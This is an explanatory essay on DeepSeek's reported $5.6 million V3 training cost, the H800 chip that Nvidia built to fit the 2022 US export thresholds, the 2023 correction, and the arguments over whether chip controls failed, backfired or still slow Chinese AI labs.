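# DeepSeek's Low Training Cost and the Debate over US Chip Export Controls

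## What did DeepSeek report, and which chips could it legally buy?

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In December 2024 it released a model called V3 and reported that the computing time to train it cost about $5.6 million, when American companies were spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train their leading models. DeepSeek had used chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips. These chips, also called GPUs, are processors suited to the parallel arithmetic of AI. Since October 2022, US export rules known as the chip controls had required a licence to sell the most advanced of them to China, and officials refused most applications. V3's low training cost therefore started an argument over whether the controls worked.

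The wider public noticed a month later, when DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is built on V3 and reasons at length before it answers, and it performed nearly as well as o1, the leading American model of that type. Nvidia's share price fell 17% on 27 January, according to Dean Ball's *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (2025). Gregory Allen, who follows AI and chip policy at the Washington think tank CSIS, put the day's loss in market value at more than $600 billion in his March 2025 report, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. By then Nvidia had regained most of it.

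### A hedge fund with its own cluster

DeepSeek began in May 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, co-founded the fund in 2015. Such trading firms often own their data centres and work hard to make them fast, but High-Flyer bought an unusual number of chips for a financial company. It had about 100 by 2015, 1,000 by 2019 and, by mid-2022, more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100, then the most advanced AI chip on sale. According to CSIS, only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had that many.

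DeepSeek's engineers described the A100 cluster, which dates from 2021, in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024). They chose a cheaper version of the A100 that plugs into ordinary server slots. Each server delivered about 83% of the performance of Nvidia's standard A100 machine at 60% of the price, and a simpler network needed 122 switches instead of the standard design's 1,320. The purchase and the cost-saving design both predate the chip controls, so DeepSeek started out with a large stock of chips that its parent had bought without needing a US licence.

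### Where the $5.576 million comes from

DeepSeek measured its training in GPU-hours, one GPU-hour being one chip working for one hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides the total into three stages. Pre-training, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000, and post-training, which shapes a raw model into a usable assistant, took 5,000. The sum is 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek then assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

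2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

The training cluster had 2,048 H800s. Dividing the hours among them gives 1,361 hours each, or about 57 days.

DeepSeek converted its reported GPU-hours to dollars at an assumed price of $2 an hour. It trained on what it called its own cluster, so it may never have paid that rate. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates V3's training cost using standard formulas that relate the size of a model and its training data to the arithmetic required. Its estimate of about 2.5 million GPU-hours is within roughly a tenth of DeepSeek's number, but comes to only $2.9 million because the paper assumes cheaper computing. An outside calculation cannot prove that DeepSeek used the hours it reported, but this one makes the number look ordinary for a model of V3's design and removes most of the reason to suspect that DeepSeek invented it.

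Much of the saving comes from that design. V3 is a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. It therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own staff, puts the training computation at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters every time. DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the then-usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed.

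DeepSeek disclosed in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, in the same paragraph as the total, that the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one component to see what it contributes.) Such work can require a lot of computation. Before the final run, DeepSeek tested its 8-bit method on a model about the size of V2, V3's predecessor, for roughly a trillion tokens. At the 155 billion operations per token that Zhao and colleagues give for V2, one such run would take about 4% of the arithmetic of V3's pre-training, and a comparison needs at least two runs. The number of experiments DeepSeek ran is unknown.

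DeepSeek's cost table includes post-training, at $10,000, or about 0.2% of the total. Allen, in *DeepSeek*, his testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, was therefore wrong to say that the figure covered only the final pre-training run. But he was partly right, because DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to teach V3 to reason during post-training, and the table omits the cost of building that model. R1's own training was cheap by the same measure. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 512 H800s running for about 198 hours on an experimental version and 80 hours on R1 itself, plus 5,000 GPU-hours to prepare data. That makes about 147,000 GPU-hours, or just under $300,000 at $2 an hour, on top of the cost of V3.

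The $5.576 million is thus a final-run cost, meaning the price of the computing time for the run that produced the released model. Ball called it a marginal cost because it omits buying the chips, building a data centre and hiring the staff. A company must also pay for these, for failed experiments and for the chips that serve users afterwards. One outside estimate put High-Flyer and DeepSeek's spending on servers alone at $1.63 billion, nearly 300 times as much. The fair comparison is with the cost of an American rival's own final run, and V3 was still cheap by that measure. Much of the coverage in January 2025 instead compared DeepSeek's figure with a rival's total spending, which makes no sense.

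### How Nvidia kept the H800 within the rules

The H800 exists because of the wording of the first chip controls. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) set two thresholds for advanced chips, and a chip needed a licence under the new entry only if it reached both.

One threshold was for processing power. BIS multiplied the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and set the threshold at a score of 4,800. A chip reaches that score if it performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The other threshold was for interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters a great deal when thousands of them train one model together. BIS set it at 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions.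 The A100's connection ran at exactly 600, so the rule covered it, but the rule would not have covered an equally powerful chip with a connection of 599.

Government sources told Allen that they had thought Chinese buyers would have to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and that a new chip designed around the thresholds would take the usual several years to develop. They had overlooked how chips are made. Because manufacturing defects are common, designers include spare parts and tiny electrical fuses that Nvidia can blow after production to switch off faulty parts. Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their interconnect without reducing their processing power, and sold them as the A800. The H800, the corresponding version of the newer and faster H100, also required minor re-engineering. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) notes that Nvidia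 released its reduced chips within months of the rule.

The H800's interconnect ran at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. Nvidia also cut the H800's performance on high-precision arithmetic, which scientific simulation needs but AI training mostly does not. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), treat the H800 as matching the H100's performance. But DeepSeek's engineers, Zhao and colleagues, call the loss of interconnect speed significant and describe how they designed V3 around it.

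The communication problem came from V3's mixture-of-experts design. DeepSeek spread the model's experts over groups of eight servers with eight chips each, and each token had to be sent to eight experts, which might sit on eight different servers. Traffic between servers is several times slower than traffic inside one, even on an H800. The engineers therefore limited each token to four servers and let the chips inside a server pass it on to one another. Communication would still have taken about as long as computation, so they scheduled the two to run at the same time and set aside up to 20 of each chip's processing units to handle the traffic. These measures took engineering effort and some computing power, but DeepSeek was still able to complete the run.

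The number of chips may have limited DeepSeek more than their speed did. The network DeepSeek built for V3 could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but the company installed just over 2,000. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to "policy and regulatory constraints", without naming the policies.

### The correction of October 2023

The US government saw its mistake quickly but did not revise the rule until 17 October 2023. Former officials told Allen that by December 2022 it was clear inside the administration that sales of the A800 and H800 were defeating the rule's purpose. Lin and Heim say the government realised this within a month of issuing the rule.

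In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was dropping interconnect speed as a test. A processing score of 4,800 was now enough on its own to bring a data-centre chip under the licence requirement. BIS also added performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from getting round the rule by selling larger numbers of smaller but equally advanced chips. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, a data-centre chip with a score as low as 1,600 now needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. The new rule also required a licence for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

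For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy chips that BIS later considered nearly as good for training as the ones it had banned. CSIS reports that Nvidia's sales to China between the end of October 2022 and the end of October 2023 exceeded $9 billion. That sum includes products with little use in AI, and Nvidia has not published how many A800s and H800s it sold. The revision restricted new sales but did not apply to chips already in China, and CSET expected Chinese companies to rely on such stockpiles. If DeepSeek bought its 2,048 H800s while their sale was legal, it broke no US rule by training V3 on them, even though Nvidia could no longer sell it those chips when the model came out.

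Nvidia answered the 2023 rule with the H20, which reverses the earlier compromise. Lin and Heim put the H100's computing performance at 6.7 times the H20's, which makes the H20 a poor chip for training. But its fast memory suits inference, which is running a model after training. Whether the United States should allow the H20's sale became a separate dispute.

| Chip | Main characteristics | Sale to China without a licence |
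|---|---|---|
| A100 | Interconnect of 600 GB/s | Until the October 2022 rule |
| A800 | A100 with slower interconnect and the same processing power | Until the October 2023 rule |
| H100 | Interconnect of 900 GB/s | Never |
| H800 | H100 with interconnect of 400 GB/s and nearly the same processing power for AI | Until the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | About 15% of the H100's processing power, with fast memory | Still legal in February 2025 |

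### Three claims that need separating

Critics of the chip controls drew several conclusions from this, often together. One is that the controls failed, because they were supposed to keep Chinese companies well behind and DeepSeek had nearly caught up. Whether they are right depends on which version of the rules DeepSeek was working under, and how far it would have got without any rules.

The claim that the controls backfired is stronger. Angela Zhang, a law professor whom CSIS quotes, argued that by limiting China's access to advanced chips the United States had "inadvertently spurred its innovation". The same people often also claim that the controls failed, but the two claims are hard to reconcile, because if a shortage of chips forced DeepSeek to economise, the controls must have caused that shortage.

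Another claim is that frontier AI no longer needs large amounts of compute, the processing power that chips supply. Investors who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 seem to have feared something like this. If it were true, even a perfectly drafted export rule would achieve little. The $5.576 million is weak evidence for the claim, because the figure covers one training run and leaves out the earlier experiments and the chips needed to serve users afterwards. Allen saw some merit in the charge that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but he flatly rejected the idea that huge numbers of advanced chips had become unnecessary.

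## Does DeepSeek show that chip controls failed or backfired?

Two days after Nvidia's shares fell, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a version of the critics' case. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that a company with plenty of computing power has little reason to use it efficiently, because it can improve its models by adding more chips. DeepSeek did not have that option, so its engineers had to find ways to train with less, and the author expected other Chinese companies to be doing the same. If so, the controls may be speeding up the progress that Washington wanted to slow.

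The author also expected China to make leading AI chips eventually. It would then have both plentiful chips and the efficient methods it had learned during the shortage. This makes the argument harder to dismiss, because a few years of scarcity could leave Chinese AI stronger in the long run, even if DeepSeek would have preferred more chips in 2024. Angela Zhang, in the passage that CSIS quotes, called China's efficiency gains "a direct response" to the restrictions.

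Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, focuses more on China's chip industry. AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025) reports that in May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said they had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. In April 2026 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Chinese researchers invent very clever algorithms because they are short of compute, and that the controls had accelerated China's chip industry. His great fear was that DeepSeek would release a model first on chips from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. If popular Chinese models ran best on Chinese hardware, customers worldwide would have a reason to buy that hardware.

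Nvidia has an obvious stake in this debate. The US government's 2025 restrictions on the H20 cost the company $5.5 billion, according to ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank that shares Huang's view. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* argues that Nvidia and its rival AMD are the only Western companies with a commercial interest in selling AI chips to China. Defenders of the controls have interests too. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, an American AI company that competes with DeepSeek and benefits if Chinese rivals lack chips. Huang complained on the podcast that the United States was giving up a huge market "for the benefit of one company", apparently meaning Anthropic, whose Mythos model was under discussion. These interests don't make either man's argument wrong, but some of the figures below come only from the two men.

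### Which rule did DeepSeek get past?

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China only because of a flaw in the October 2022 rule. Lin and Heim conclude that V3 exposed gaps in the early rules but did not show that controls cannot work. They argue that DeepSeek would have had to train on the much slower H20 if the government had fixed the flaw sooner. Allen likewise attributes much of DeepSeek's success to the flawed 2022 rule.

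The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) adds that Chinese labs were not yet far behind in hardware when R1 came out, because the 2023 rule set a fixed limit on performance and Nvidia had only just begun to deliver Blackwell, the generation of chips after Hopper. The think tank expected the gap to widen as Nvidia released chips that Chinese labs could not buy and the labs' stockpiles aged.

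This is a good defence of a well-drafted rule that officials enforce promptly, but a critic can reply that the United States has seldom had one. BIS took a year to correct its first rule, and Lin and Heim themselves list other lapses. In July 2024 news reports revealed a plan to ban exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, but the ban came only in December, and Chinese companies had time to stockpile it. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's chips, also made at least hundreds of thousands of restricted chip dies (the silicon at the heart of a chip) for Huawei. Brookings points to a black market and to the use of data centres abroad. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is more powerful than any chip it had approved for China before. If delays, loopholes and reversals are normal, V3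 is fair evidence of how the policy works in practice.

How much this matters depends on what the controls were for. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei doubted that their designers had meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He was more concerned with whether China could get the millions of chips that the most powerful AI systems would need in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that a billion dollars' worth of trade can be hidden, but that $100 billion would be hard to hide. By that standard, a lab that trained a good model on 2,048 H800s had not defeated the controls.

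However, the officials who wrote the first rule had a stricter standard. They expected it to leave Chinese buyers with the old V100. The rule failed by that standard, and V3 shows what the failure allowed. V3 is much weaker evidence about the replacement rule, which was only 14 months old when the model came out and did not cover chips already in China.

### Did scarcity help DeepSeek?

Allen accepts part of the backfire argument. He writes that DeepSeek concentrated on savings that suited the H800 because this was the most attractive research open to it. But he objects that every leading lab was already trying to become more efficient, with or without controls. DeepSeek's history supports this objection, since High-Flyer's engineers were cutting the cost of A100 servers and networks in 2021, before the controls existed.

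Amodei explains that rich labs also care about efficiency, because a lab that halves the cost of a given result usually spends the same money and gets a better model. The saving is therefore worth at least as much to a company with a large budget as to one with a small one. Brookings was probably wrong to suggest that American engineers had little reason to economise.

Allen also objects that critics do not consider how far China would have got without the controls. Before October 2022, leading Chinese companies were spending nearly as much on data centres as American ones and producing more AI patents. By March 2025 the world's largest AI cluster, built in Memphis by Elon Musk's company xAI, contained 200,000 H100s, almost 100 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. Allen thinks it "entirely possible" that China would have led the world in AI if its companies had been free to build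 on that scale. Nobody can test this, but the claim that the controls backfired also depends on what would have happened without them. Critics who make that claim must show that Chinese AI is better than it would have been with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, and DeepSeek's success does not show this.

Allen also argues that the controls helped American buyers. Since 2022 customers have wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply, so each chip sold to China would have left one fewer for another customer, usually an American one. Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, described a dinner at which he and Musk begged Huang to take their money. This benefit is real, but it lasts only as long as the shortage and has no bearing on why DeepSeek became so efficient.

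In an interview with Jordan Schneider, *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (2025), Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI after six years running policy research there, asked why not take away the American companies' chips if having fewer is better. Lin and Heim similarly argue that if scarcity produced better innovation, start-ups with little computing power would lead the field.

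Brundage's test is a good argument against the view that a chip shortage helps a lab, but it does not address the narrower claim that scarcity changes what engineers look for. A lab can be worse off overall and still discover something that a lab with more chips would have missed or found later. V3 probably contains examples, such as limiting each token to four servers, which DeepSeek's engineers would have had less reason to do with H100s. Brundage agreed that the controls had made DeepSeek's efficiency more likely, and thought the company might have found some techniques sooner than American labs.

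The controls backfired in this way only if such discoveries were worth more to China than the chips it went without, which seems unlikely. Research into better methods uses a lot of computing power, as ChinaTalk points out, so a chip shortage also reduces the number of ideas a lab can try. DeepSeek also published its methods. American labs can use them on far more chips, so Allen thinks these labs may gain more from DeepSeek's work than Chinese companies do. Brundage concluded that "imperfect is not the same as counterproductive". A policy can push a rival towards efficiency and still slow it down overall.

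Defenders of the controls disagree about what made DeepSeek efficient. Brundage and Allen accept that scarcity steered it towards efficiency. Amodei denies that the controls were the main cause and credits the talent of DeepSeek's engineers. He cites an unconfirmed report that the company had 50,000 Hopper chips to argue that its resources were not far below those of American labs.

The view that DeepSeek had nearly enough chips is awkward for supporters of the controls. It implies that scarcity did not make DeepSeek efficient, but also that the controls had done little to restrain China's best lab by the end of 2024. Brundage and Allen can claim that the controls had a real effect, but they must also admit that some of DeepSeek's efficiency came from them. Their account fits the design of V3 better, and it also fits the complaints of DeepSeek's chief executive about the chip ban.

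### Was V3 cheaper than the trend predicted?

Amodei has a better argument, which is that V3's low cost needs no special explanation. The cost of training a model to a given standard falls every year as methods and chips improve, and Amodei guesses that it falls by a factor of about four. The essay compares V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2024, and with OpenAI's GPT-4o. An equally good model trained up to a year later should cost three to four times less. Amodei also judged V3 to be weaker than the American models, by about as much as if its developers had halved their training budget. Taking the upper figure:

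4 (a year of falling costs) × 2 (a weaker model) = 8

On this reckoning, a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as its American predecessors.

Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million to $50 million, an eighth of it is $3.75 million to $6.25 million, so DeepSeek's $5.576 million is roughly in line with the trend.

The result depends on uncertain numbers. The fourfold rate is a guess, although Lin and Heim's trends give about the same rate. They report that better algorithms halve the computing power needed every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year, and that hardware performance for the same cost doubles every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. Multiplied together, these give about four. But DeepSeek used a 2022 generation of chips, so it may have gained little from better hardware. Amodei also describes V3 as close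 to American models only seven to ten months older, which leaves less time for costs to fall. The factor of two is one company's judgement of a competitor's model. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time and keeps the illustrative $30–50 million for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Assumption | Expected saving | Expected cost of V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's figures | 8 times | $3.8–6.3 million |
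| No gain from better hardware | 5.7 times | $5.3–8.8 million |
| Gap of seven to ten months | 4.5–6.3 times | $4.7–11.1 million |
| V3 as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 times | $7.5–12.5 million |

If all three changes applied at once, the cost expected from the trend would be about $13–27 million, or two to five times what V3 cost. The comparison also assumes that Anthropic counted its costs roughly as DeepSeek did. V3 was therefore between ordinary and impressively cheap for its date. Scarcity may explain part of any extra saving, but most of the fall in cost would have happened anyway. Amodei concluded that the new development was a Chinese company being the first to demonstrate the saving.

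### Have the controls helped Huawei?

Allen's objections and Brundage's test are about AI labs, so they barely address the argument about China's own chip industry. Brundage said he was not sure whether the controls had led China to invest more in chips, but he maintained that China was still behind and that the controls were still slowing it down.

Critics who say the controls backfired argue that Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips because they were better and easier to program. When the United States restricted those chips, some of the money Chinese companies would have spent on them went to Chinese suppliers, and the Chinese government had a stronger reason to support those suppliers. ITIF adds that Nvidia loses revenue it could have spent on developing its next products.

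Sales figures for 2026 give this some support. The research firm IDC estimates that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of the year, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. IDC's 34% is hard to reconcile with Huang's statement that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is now zero, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*. The Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, and argues that Washington "incubated" the industry it was trying to hold back.

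But Huawei has not filled the gap that Nvidia left. IDC's figures imply that Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 chips, while Huawei's rose by no more than 272,000. Other Chinese companies also sold more, but Chinese chips are less powerful than Nvidia's, so chip counts overstate how much of the gap they filled. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He adds that the Ascend 950PR, which Huawei launched in 2026, is still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. By one count, Chinese chips now have more than half of the Chinese market, but Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

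Huang answers that China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, since it has plenty of electricity. Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, asks why anyone would then pay so much for Nvidia's chips. Smith also notes that Huang describes China in the same interview both as having enough compute and as being short of it.

Defenders answer the claim about Huawei by arguing that China would have built its own chip industry anyway. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, asked two of them about the critics' argument a year after R1's release. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, said it was unrealistic to think that China would have stayed dependent on Western technology indefinitely. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security agreed that China would probably eventually succeed, and saw the real choice as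 whether to equip it to compete now. The same article puts Chinese government spending on semiconductors at well over $150 billion from 2014 to 2030, under a programme that began eight years before the chip controls.

This shows that China would have tried without the controls, but not that it would have moved as fast. Chinese companies were still buying Nvidia's chips in large numbers in 2022, and it is hard to believe that Huawei would have sold so many of its own if those companies had been free to keep buying Nvidia's. The critics are probably right that the controls brought Huawei customers.

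To make competitive chips, Huawei needs advanced manufacturing equipment as well as customers, and the United States and its allies restrict China's access to that equipment. The most important restrictions cover extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Allen expected that without these machines Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, would stay at 7 nanometres, or perhaps a flawed version of 5, for many years, while American chip companies moved on to 2 and beyond. Sanders regards the equipment controls as the most important obstacle to a Chinese industry that could outcompete America's. These controls are separate from the chip controls, so the United States could keep them while selling China more Nvidia chips, or tighten both. ChinaTalk reported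 that, as of April 2026, the Trump administration had made almost no progress in closing the loopholes in the equipment rules.

Lifting the chip controls now would probably not win back the Chinese market either. Chinese companies need their own government's approval to import even the Nvidia chips that US rules allow, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026). *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that Beijing was already encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips instead by the time President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200. Critics can fairly blame the controls for some of that change in Chinese policy, but Washington alone can no longer restore Nvidia's lost sales.

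## Does a shortage of chips still hold Chinese labs back?

Defenders of the controls expected a shortage of chips to hurt Chinese labs more over time. Heim and Sihao Huang argued this on ChinaTalk in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. They accepted that DeepSeek's achievement was real, but pointed out that any gain in efficiency has two effects. It lets a small lab reach an ability that used to require a large cluster (the access effect), and it lets a lab with a large cluster build something better than before (the performance effect).

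If a new method makes training three times as efficient, a lab with 2,000 chips can do what used to take 6,000, and a lab with 200,000 can do what used to take 600,000. The larger lab still has a hundred times as much effective computing power. Heim and Huang wrote that Americans should be glad DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,000 H800s rather than 200,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

How reassuring this is depends on the purpose of the controls. If the United States wants to stay ahead of China, the ratio between the two labs matters, and the new method does not change it. If it wants to keep a particular dangerous ability out of China's hands, the access effect will eventually defeat that aim, because developing that ability keeps getting cheaper. Heim and Huang concede this, and say that controls provide a delay that governments should use to prepare for the misuse of AI.

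### Why the effect might come late

In early 2025 Chinese companies were still using data centres they had filled with tens of thousands of chips before the restrictions, while American companies were building for hundreds of thousands. Heim and Huang expected the real test to come when the Chinese data centres needed upgrading or expanding. If the next generation of models took 100,000 chips to train, Chinese labs would have great difficulty keeping up.

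They also thought a single training run was a poor test of the controls. A determined lab can find 2,000 chips for two months, but AI companies typically use 60–80% of their computing power for inference, or running trained models. A shortage of chips for inference raises costs and limits how many customers a company can serve. It also slows research, because labs use existing models to generate training data for new ones.

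Brundage took this argument to its extreme in Schneider's interview. Even a lab with the best possible model, in the smallest possible form, would want to run many copies of it. It could use them on different problems, or generate hundreds of attempts at one hard problem and keep the best. Brundage compared this to having an hour of Einstein's time instead of a minute.

This is a good reason to think that chips will stay valuable no matter how efficient models become. We can conclude less from it about security, because some dangerous uses need few copies of a model. Heim and Huang note that a chip shortage could seriously hinder mass surveillance, but would matter less for an application with a single user.

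### What Liang Wenfeng said

The best-known statement about chips by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, comes from an interview with a Chinese publication in July 2024, five months before V3's release. Asked whether he planned to raise money, he said that money had never been the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (ChinaTalk's translation, *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*, 2024). Few people in Washington were paying attention to DeepSeek at the time, so he was probably not trying to influence US policy.

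People often quote another of Liang's remarks from the same interview, that four times as much computing power is needed. Allen reads this as the penalty for using H800s, and Heim and Huang present it as DeepSeek's "compute disadvantage". But Liang was explaining why Chinese models trained less efficiently than the best foreign ones. He estimated a twofold gap in model structure and training dynamics, and perhaps another twofold gap in how much a model learns from its data:

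2 × 2 = 4 times the computing power for the same result

Liang was comparing China's best work with the world's best, and he did not mention chips in that answer. He complains about the embargo much later in the interview, although Heim and Huang quote the two remarks together. His answer therefore seems to be about methods. By his estimate, a Chinese lab would have needed four times as much computing power as its American rivals even if it used the same chips. The H800 did not cause this gap, but the gap made a chip shortage more harmful. The estimate also counts against the view that scarcity had already made Chinese labs unusually efficient by mid-2024.

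### Chip supply in 2025 and 2026

Heim and Huang warned that DeepSeek had not yet shown it could cope with a surge of users. In February 2025, DeepSeek stopped selling new credits to developers for about three weeks because it was short of server capacity. Zhipu, another leading Chinese lab, capped new sign-ups for its coding service in January 2026. Demand exceeded supply in both cases, but American companies with far more chips have had disruptions too, so these episodes don't show how much of the shortfall the export controls caused.

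More detailed evidence comes from leaked minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors in 2026. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that Liang attributed all the differences in talent, models and applications to differences in computing power. DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes, and Bloomberg said it had not verified them, in a report carried by Fortune (2026). They are probably genuine, because The Low Down (2026), a newsletter on Asian technology, had reported on the four-hour meeting before a transcript began to circulate, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says the leak reportedly made Liang so angry that he paused a new funding round. Still, Liang was asking investors for money, which gave him a reason to blame a lack of resources.

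According to the minutes, DeepSeek's computing power was equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, a tenth of what xAI had in a single cluster in March 2025. Most of this hardware had arrived in the previous two months, so DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 chips earlier in the year, unless the count leaves out rented chips. This lower figure is hard to reconcile with the reported 50,000 Hopper chips that Amodei and others cited in January 2025. Heim and Huang had used the 50,000 figure to suggest that DeepSeek needed many chips to develop methods that require few.

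Liang told the investors that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their computing power. He blamed both US restrictions and China's lower investment in AI. He said that the largest models used about 800 billion parameters at a time, roughly ten times as many as China's best. DeepSeek had just raised more than $7 billion, but it could not afford to train a model that size even if it spent all of that on computing power. In 2024 he had said that money was not a problem. By 2026 DeepSeek was short of both money and chips, so lifting the controls alone would not have closed the gap.

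Huawei can fill only part of the gap. ChinaTalk reports that it allocated 16,000 Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. The minutes describe Huawei's newest large system as comparable to Nvidia's GB200 systems in performance and price, and identify production capacity as the main constraint. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) cites Chinese practitioners who put Huawei's chips about two generations behind. Both assessments may be right if Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them, as Huang suggests, but it would then need to produce even more chips. Yao Shunyu of Tencent also named production capacity as a main bottleneck in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

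Chinese labs have also used chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for access to large amounts of this computing power. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. A week after the rule took effect, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited people familiar with the company as saying it expected this gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

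This forecast comes from anonymous sources, but it is unusually direct evidence that a leading Chinese lab depends on American chips. It also means the shortage was milder before November 2026 than the rules on exports to China would suggest.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

If the shortage were getting worse, Chinese models would probably be falling further behind. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index and finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In a more recent comparison, Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this is a rough guide to the gap between the countries.

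The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two. CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260:

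3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were therefore about 12 times V4's. On a task that V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI isn't neutral, because it belongs to the department that runs the chip controls. However, it chose its tests in advance, and two of them used tasks that were not public. On one of these, which involves rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, they scored 97% and 100%. DeepSeek's own selection of tests probably made V4 look closer to the frontier than it was.

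Estimates of the gap as a percentage have the same problem. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% from June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October. When the best models get nearly every question right, their scores differ little even if one is much better at harder work.

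How well Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, compares with leading models depends on the test. Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that it had "all but erased" the American lead. It ranked first for front-end web code in a comparison based on people's preferences. But The Decoder reports that it solved only about 39% of the problems on a very hard mathematics test, while some American models scored close to 90%. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found it significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest leading models.

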